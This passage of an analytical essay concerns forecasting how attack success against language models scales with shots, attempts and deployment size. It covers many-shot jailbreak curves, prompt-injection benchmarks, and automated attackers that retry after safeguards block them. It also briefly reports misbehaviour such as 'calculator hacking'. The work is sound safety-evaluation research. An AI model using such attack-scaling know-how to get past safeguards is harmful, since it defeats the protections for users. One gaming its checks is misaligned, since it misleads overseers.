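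Among attack studies, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) has close to the right data. It tested all 400 HarmBench requests with 0 to 256 shots and three tries per request, and scored how harmful each reply was. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average harmfulness rose sharply between 8 and 32 shots and then levelled off. The plateau could mean that every request reached a middling score, or that some succeeded fully and others never would. The published table gives averages and standard errors across requests, but the per-request scores behind it could distinguish these cases. Those scores would still give imperfect item curves, because taking the best of three tries mixes the effect of attempts with the effect of shots.

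The data behind *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* are less suitable because the target questions are random, so there is no fixed set to follow from short prompts to long ones.

### How the tests can go wrong

The most obvious obstacle to fitting single questions is noise, which for NLL comes from the choice of examples. Suppose a new draw of examples typically changes a question's NLL by a factor of 2.7, or one unit of natural logarithm. In the test with 4, 16 and 64 shots, the power law and the exponential predict results that differ by 2.1 units. With 20 independent draws at each length, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.55 units, which is small enough to distinguish the two. A single draw would raise it to about 2.4 units, too large to tell them apart.

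Success rates need far more data. Estimating a 50% success rate on one question with a standard error of 10 percentage points takes 25 replies, and the researcher has to repeat this for every question and prompt length. The judge can also introduce errors. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* points out that a model confused by a very long prompt may copy harmful text from the examples without answering the target question. A judge that checks only for harmful content would count this as a success.

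Points from the same sequence of examples are not independent, because each prompt keeps the previous examples and adds one. If the added example is especially effective, the NLL drops and may stay low for the rest of the curve. This would look like a threshold specific to the question, even though it came from the particular draw of examples. Averaging over draws removes this spurious threshold but can also smooth away a real one, so researchers need to look at both the individual sequences and their average. Error estimates should come from resampling whole sequences and questions, because treating 64 related points as independent makes the results look much more precise than they are.

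Selecting questions can also change the answer. Removing the questions with the highest NLL at long prompts will steepen the average even if the questions differ only by noise, which is another reason to select on one set of draws and fit on another. Selection can happen before the experiment begins, too. *Belief Dynamics* used datasets on which models were expected to reach nearly 100% within 128 shots, in order to show the whole curve. This is sensible for the paper's purpose, but it tends to leave out the slow questions that a mixture needs to produce a power law.

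The final problem is comparing formulas fairly. For 100 questions without floors, a power law with a shared exponent has 101 parameters, one intercept per question plus the exponent. Exponentials with separate rates have 200. They might fit better only because they have more parameters, so the comparison should include power laws with separate exponents, which also have 200. A hierarchical model like the one Evans and colleagues used for practice data would keep the estimates for noisy questions from becoming extreme.

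One formula may be more flexible than another even if both have the same number of parameters, so testing predictions on longer prompts and new draws of examples is safer than comparing fits to the same data. It also helps to choose the questions, formulas and prompt lengths before seeing the results. A researcher who chooses afterwards could probably find support for either account by trying different formulas, ways of sorting the questions and ranges of shots. Canale, for example, preregistered his measurements of how the effort of correcting a model grows with its size.

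## Extrapolating the curves to forecast risk

Developers can use a fitted curve to estimate how many shots make an attack reliable, how much risk a longer context window adds, or how often a model will fail across a deployment. These estimates usually concern conditions nobody has measured. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, a window of 8,192 tokens held about 48 shots. A million-token window would hold nearly 6,000 shots of the same length, but Anil and colleagues tested at most 256. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, going from 48 shots to 6,000 would divide the NLL by about 11.

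A forecast over that distance can fail even if every question follows a power law exactly, and it can succeed even if none does.

### Two curves that agree up to 128 shots

If the harmful answer to a question is a single token, such as "yes", the chance of that answer is e^(−NLL). A researcher might measure the NLL at n = 1, 8, 32 and 128 shots and find that two formulas seem to fit: 4n^(−0.5) and 4n^(−0.6) + 0.15.

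| Shots | NLL, no floor | Chance of harmful answer, no floor | NLL, floor of 0.15 | Chance of harmful answer, floor of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.8% | 4.15 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 1.41 | 24% | 1.30 | 27% |
| 32 | 0.71 | 49% | 0.65 | 52% |
| 128 | 0.35 | 70% | 0.37 | 69% |
| 1,440 | 0.11 | 90% | 0.20 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 96% | 0.17 | 85% |

The two NLLs differ by less than 10% at each of the four measured lengths. But the curve without a floor reaches 90% success near 1,440 shots, while the curve with a floor of 0.15 never exceeds about 86%, because e^(−0.15) is about 0.86.

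A line can fit the data well and still give the wrong forecast. If the curve with the floor is the true one, a straight line fitted to its four points on logarithmic axes has an R² of 0.995 and misses no point by more than about 7%. Extrapolating the line gives 90% success at around 1,340 shots, where the true rate would be 82%.

With exact measurements, the bend would be visible, because the local exponent of the curve with the floor falls from 0.56 between 1 and 8 shots to 0.50 between 8 and 32 and 0.41 between 32 and 128. But if each measured NLL has an error of 10%, the last exponent has a standard error of about 0.1, so the decline could easily be noise. One measurement at 1,024 shots would distinguish the two curves much better, because the NLL there is 0.125 without the floor and 0.21 with it.

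This uncertainty matters only for thresholds beyond the data. Both curves reach 60% success at about the same point, after 61 shots without the floor and 55 with it.

### Four sources of error

The error in this example comes from an unseen floor. A floor in the NLL directly limits the success rate for a one-token answer, but not for a long one, because the model can give a harmful reply with different wording. For long answers, ASR is instead limited by the share of questions that the model refuses at every prompt length, which the NLL of one fixed reply does not reveal.

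A drifting exponent can make the forecast loss too low or too high. If questions follow power laws whose exponents have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average curve flattens slowly. A power law fitted to its values at 10 and 100 shots underestimates the loss at 10,000 shots by about 15%. If the questions follow exponentials, the average curve eventually steepens, and the error can be far larger. In the earlier mixture of three exponential rates, the loss at 1,000 shots was 1/28 of what the power law predicted. The second error is more dangerous because the attack works better than forecast.

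The mix of questions can also change between testing and deployment. Suppose 90% of test questions are easy and follow 4n^(−0.5), while 10% are hard and follow 12n^(−0.5), which has the same exponent but is three times as high. At 1,440 shots, the average success rate is 88% on the test, but 75% if real attackers ask nine hard questions for every easy one.

A benchmark of repeated prompt injection attempts shows how much the choice of test items can matter. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 4.8% for the same model, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The newer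 test also sent some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a safety classifier blocked them. But attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded about equally often with and without this fallback, so the added scenarios and attacks are the more likely cause of the increase.

Finally, the model or its safeguards may change. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that prompt injections against an agent using a graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A curve fitted to the model without safeguards will therefore forecast the wrong risk for a product that has them. A curve fitted before safety training will also be wrong if the training changes the slope, as it did in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment.

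If every question follows a power law with the same exponent and no floor, a forecast cannot miss a floor or be thrown off by a drifting exponent. The other two errors remain possible, because the height of the average still depends on the mix of questions and a new safeguard can change every curve. If the questions follow power laws with different exponents or with floors, all four errors are possible. Showing that the law holds for each question would therefore make extrapolation safer, but only for the same system and similar questions.

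#### When the average is enough

A population law is good enough for forecasting the average over a similar mix of items, as long as the system stays the same and the forecast does not go far beyond the range where the law has been checked. For example, a developer can use it to estimate how many of 1,000 similar attacks will succeed without knowing which ones will.

VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every item had the same 4.7% chance on each independent attempt, the rate would be about 99% after a hundred attempts. A power law in −log(ASR) fitted to the first two figures predicts 68%, much closer to the reported 63.0%. The attacker adapted its strategy, so the attempts were not independent and no theorem guarantees this result. This is also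 only one series, extrapolated from ten attempts to a hundred.

The average attack success rate is not enough to forecast risk when a single failure would be catastrophic, because the forecast then depends on the most vulnerable items, which may contribute almost nothing to the average. It is also not enough when attackers choose their questions after seeing which ones work.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a deployment

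A deployment contains many more prompts than any evaluation, so its worst failures may never occur in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates these failures with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The horizontal axis of its curve is the number of different prompts, rather than the number of shots in one prompt or attempts on one question.

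For each evaluation prompt they measure an elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives information even when no sampled output is harmful, since a prompt with p = 0.01 is more worrying than one with p = 0.000001. They convert p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier prompt. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For many distributions, log S is close to a straight line at the top end:

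log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, by setting S = 1/n. Solving for ψ and converting back to a probability gives

−log p = e^(b/a) · n^(−1/|a|)

This is a power law in the number of prompts. For example, suppose one evaluation prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. The negative logarithm of the probability halves, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have an elicitation probability of about 0.1, and the worst of 100,000 about 0.32.

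In this method, each prompt contributes one fixed probability, not a curve. The power law describes how risk varies across prompts, so it is a population law by construction. It therefore depends on the mix of prompts and is unaffected by the dispute over item curves.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model without safety training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They measured how likely four Claude models were to produce one specific harmful sentence, and used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In a separate test, they varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and measured how often the model chose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions.

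The table gives the average error in the base-10 logarithm, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
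| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that cause misaligned answers | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. But 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of the average. With 900 evaluation prompts and 90,000 deployment prompts, 86% of forecasts were that close. Underestimates matter because they give developers false confidence, and the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

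The baseline's poor results do not contradict Biroli's success with a log-normal distribution for repeated attempts. Jones and colleagues also call their baseline log-normal, but they apply the distribution to −log p, while Biroli applies it to p itself.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of real danger, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling replies and checking whether each contained a key piece of information. The average logarithmic error fell to 0.17. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%, which is useful but leaves many errors for a yes/no forecast.

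#### What the method assumes

The method assumes that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt to the model. It also assumes that the evaluation set is large enough to reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. Because the fit uses only ten scores, a few unusual prompts can change it considerably.

The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion takes six. On a logarithmic plot, the forecast error caused by an error in the slope grows with the distance extrapolated. A larger deployment can also contain kinds of prompts that never appeared in the evaluation. Jones and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they expect the method to extend to deployments with billions of prompts on the grounds that this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic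 plot.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecasts can fail over much shorter distances. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

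One analysis divides the forecast error into random noise, curvature in the upper end of the distribution, and the effect of rare kinds of input. When the line is fitted in the usual way, noise tends to make forecasts too high. Curvature can make them too high or too low. Missing a rare kind of risky input makes them too low, and a better fit can't correct this if the common inputs contain no information about the rare ones.

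Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated the last problem with a game in which users try to make a model reveal a password. Only 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A random evaluation set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. When they also drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

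Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. The approach requires risk scores for large sets of training tasks, and training against a risk score can make that score a less reliable measure of danger. They therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

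*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more reliable forecasts on 7,725 prompts, made by paraphrasing 309 harmful requests 25 times each. The researchers used a random 30% of the prompts as the evaluation set and forecast risk on the other 70%, the deployment set. This was an easy test, because almost every request would have had paraphrases in both sets, and the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the evaluation set. The test shows that the method works when deployment closely resembles the evaluation, but not that it can anticipate new kinds of requests.

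### Predicting many attempts from a few

For repeated attempts on the same items, the practical problem is cost. A developer may be able to afford 20 attempts per item but need the success rate after 1,000. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compare ways to make this prediction. (Pass@k is the share of items solved within k attempts, so for an attack it is the ASR after k attempts.)

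They criticise the common method of fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. The points are not independent, because the success rates for 1, 2, 3 and more attempts all come from the same outcomes. A hundred points may therefore contain far less information than they seem to. The points also differ in precision, which an ordinary fit ignores.

A further problem is that a small budget may show only the beginning of the curve. Kazdan and colleagues consider a failure rate with two terms, in which the larger term falls faster. For example, take

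0.9·k^(−0.8) + 0.1·k^(−0.2)

The failure rate is 1 with one attempt and 0.21 with ten. A power law through those points predicts 0.002 after 10,000 attempts, but the true value is 0.016, about nine times higher. The slowly decaying term makes up a tenth of the failure rate with one attempt and about 30% with ten, but nearly all of it after 10,000.

Kazdan and colleagues estimate how success rates vary across items, assuming a Beta distribution, and calculate the curve from that distribution instead of fitting the curve itself. They fit the distribution directly to the counts of successes and attempts, which avoids treating an item with no successes in 20 attempts as impossible. Inserting each measured success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k would forecast no success for that item, however many attempts are made, and Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that this method gives biased results.

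They also spend more of the budget on hard items, which determine the curve at large k, by always choosing an item with the fewest successes so far for the next attempt. In simulations, this helped most when the set had many easy items and a few very hard ones. On the real data, they could not clearly separate its benefit from that of the improved fitting method.

The tests used programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts on each item. The researchers fitted their method to between about one and a hundred attempts per item and predicted success at up to 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were the closest to the measured rates across the models and datasets. Straight-line fits did particularly badly and often predicted success rates above 100%.

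Hughes and colleagues' power law is in −log(ASR), so it always gives a success rate below 100%. The line that Kazdan and colleagues describe can exceed 100% because it models the success rate itself as a power of k. Its impossible predictions are therefore not evidence against Hughes and colleagues' power law, but the problems with correlated points and unseen slow terms apply to both formulas.

The method assumes that each item has a fixed success rate and that each attempt is a fresh draw, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from refusals. It also depends on the Beta distribution, whose accuracy for very hard items is disputed, and even unlimited data would not correct a wrong choice of distribution. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that developers need predictions for several orders of magnitude more attempts than they made. With 10,000 attempts per item, they could not measure success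 rates below about one in 10,000.

Their estimator cannot predict the effect of more shots, because adding a shot changes the success rate that it assumes is fixed. It could estimate success over many attempts at one prompt length. Forecasting the effects of more shots and more attempts together would require repeating the measurements at several lengths and then extrapolating the distribution of success rates, which adds another uncertain step.

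### What developers publish

Recent system cards report measured attack success rates by number of attempts. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives these rates for the enlarged prompt-injection benchmark. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark with model developers, the British government's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

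| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

These figures are useful for comparing models at the same budget but are a poor basis for extrapolation. For Fable 5.1, five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs. If all items had the same success rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 1.05%, almost exactly the published figure. The data therefore show no sign that items differ, but five successes could hardly reveal such differences. As models become more robust, researchers need many more attempts to learn anything about the shape of the curve.

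A test with no successful attacks has the same limitation. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per attempt.

Anthropic also tests cyber safeguards with an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls to the model. The attacker sees when the safeguards block a request and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. This is more realistic than 400 independent attempts, but the simple formula for repeated attempts does not apply because it assumes independence.

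OpenAI has tested another way to forecast failures across a deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, generate the next reply with the new model, and count the failures. They then compare the predicted rates with those measured after release. This method estimates failure rates directly from a sample, without assuming the shape of a curve.

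The researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before looking at the measured rates. Most predictions for this and two earlier releases were within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which they predicted at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured at 35.2, about 21 times as many.

Simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Its advantage was clearer where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with better estimates in 8 of 11 such categories.

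Differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, contributed more to the worst prediction errors than changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A curve fitted to laboratory prompts could mispredict real-world risk for the same reason, even if the questions are representative.

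Direct sampling cannot measure very rare failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that deployment simulation loses resolution as events become rarer. If a failure occurs once in ten million replies, a sample of 100,000 will almost certainly contain none, but a deployment of a billion replies will contain about a hundred. These cases again require extrapolation, and methods like that of Jones and colleagues are meant for them.

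No developer appears to have published a release decision that depends on extrapolating a curve of attack success against the number of shots or attempts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes its simulations as a complement to targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail. This limited role is reasonable given the size of the errors.

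### Making forecasts that others can check

The most useful check is to predict results at a larger budget and then measure them. A researcher could fit NLL at up to 32 shots, record a forecast for 256, and then run the longer prompts. The test should include a simple baseline, such as assuming no change from the previous model, because a forecast can correlate well with the results and still add little beyond that baseline. The test should also use several fitting ranges. In the Bayesian comparison on small artificial models, the formula that predicted best from the first 5% of the curve was no longer best from the first 10%.

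Publishing results for each item would let others test the forecast in ways the original researchers did not plan, such as changing the mix of items to resemble a particular deployment, removing faulty questions, or fitting separate curves. The record for each item should contain the NLL at every prompt length and draw of examples, along with the numbers of attempts and successes. Researchers can identify items by number and broad category to avoid publishing dangerous prompts or replies.

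Forecasters should also fit several kinds of curve, including one with a floor and one whose exponent can change. If the curves agree over the observed range but diverge beyond it, the gap between them is part of the forecast's uncertainty. A confidence interval from a single formula leaves out that gap and can be very narrow even when the formula is wrong.

A forecast should also state the largest number of shots it covers. Correctly predicting the success rate at 256 shots from data up to 32 is an eightfold extrapolation, so it gives some support for extrapolating from 256 shots to about 2,000, but much less for going to 6,000. This limit applies only to the tested model, safeguards and mix of items, and changing any of them requires new measurements. In the two-curve example, a researcher with data up to 128 shots could reasonably forecast a success rate of roughly 81% to 88% at 1,024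 shots, but should not forecast how many shots the attack needs to reach 90%.
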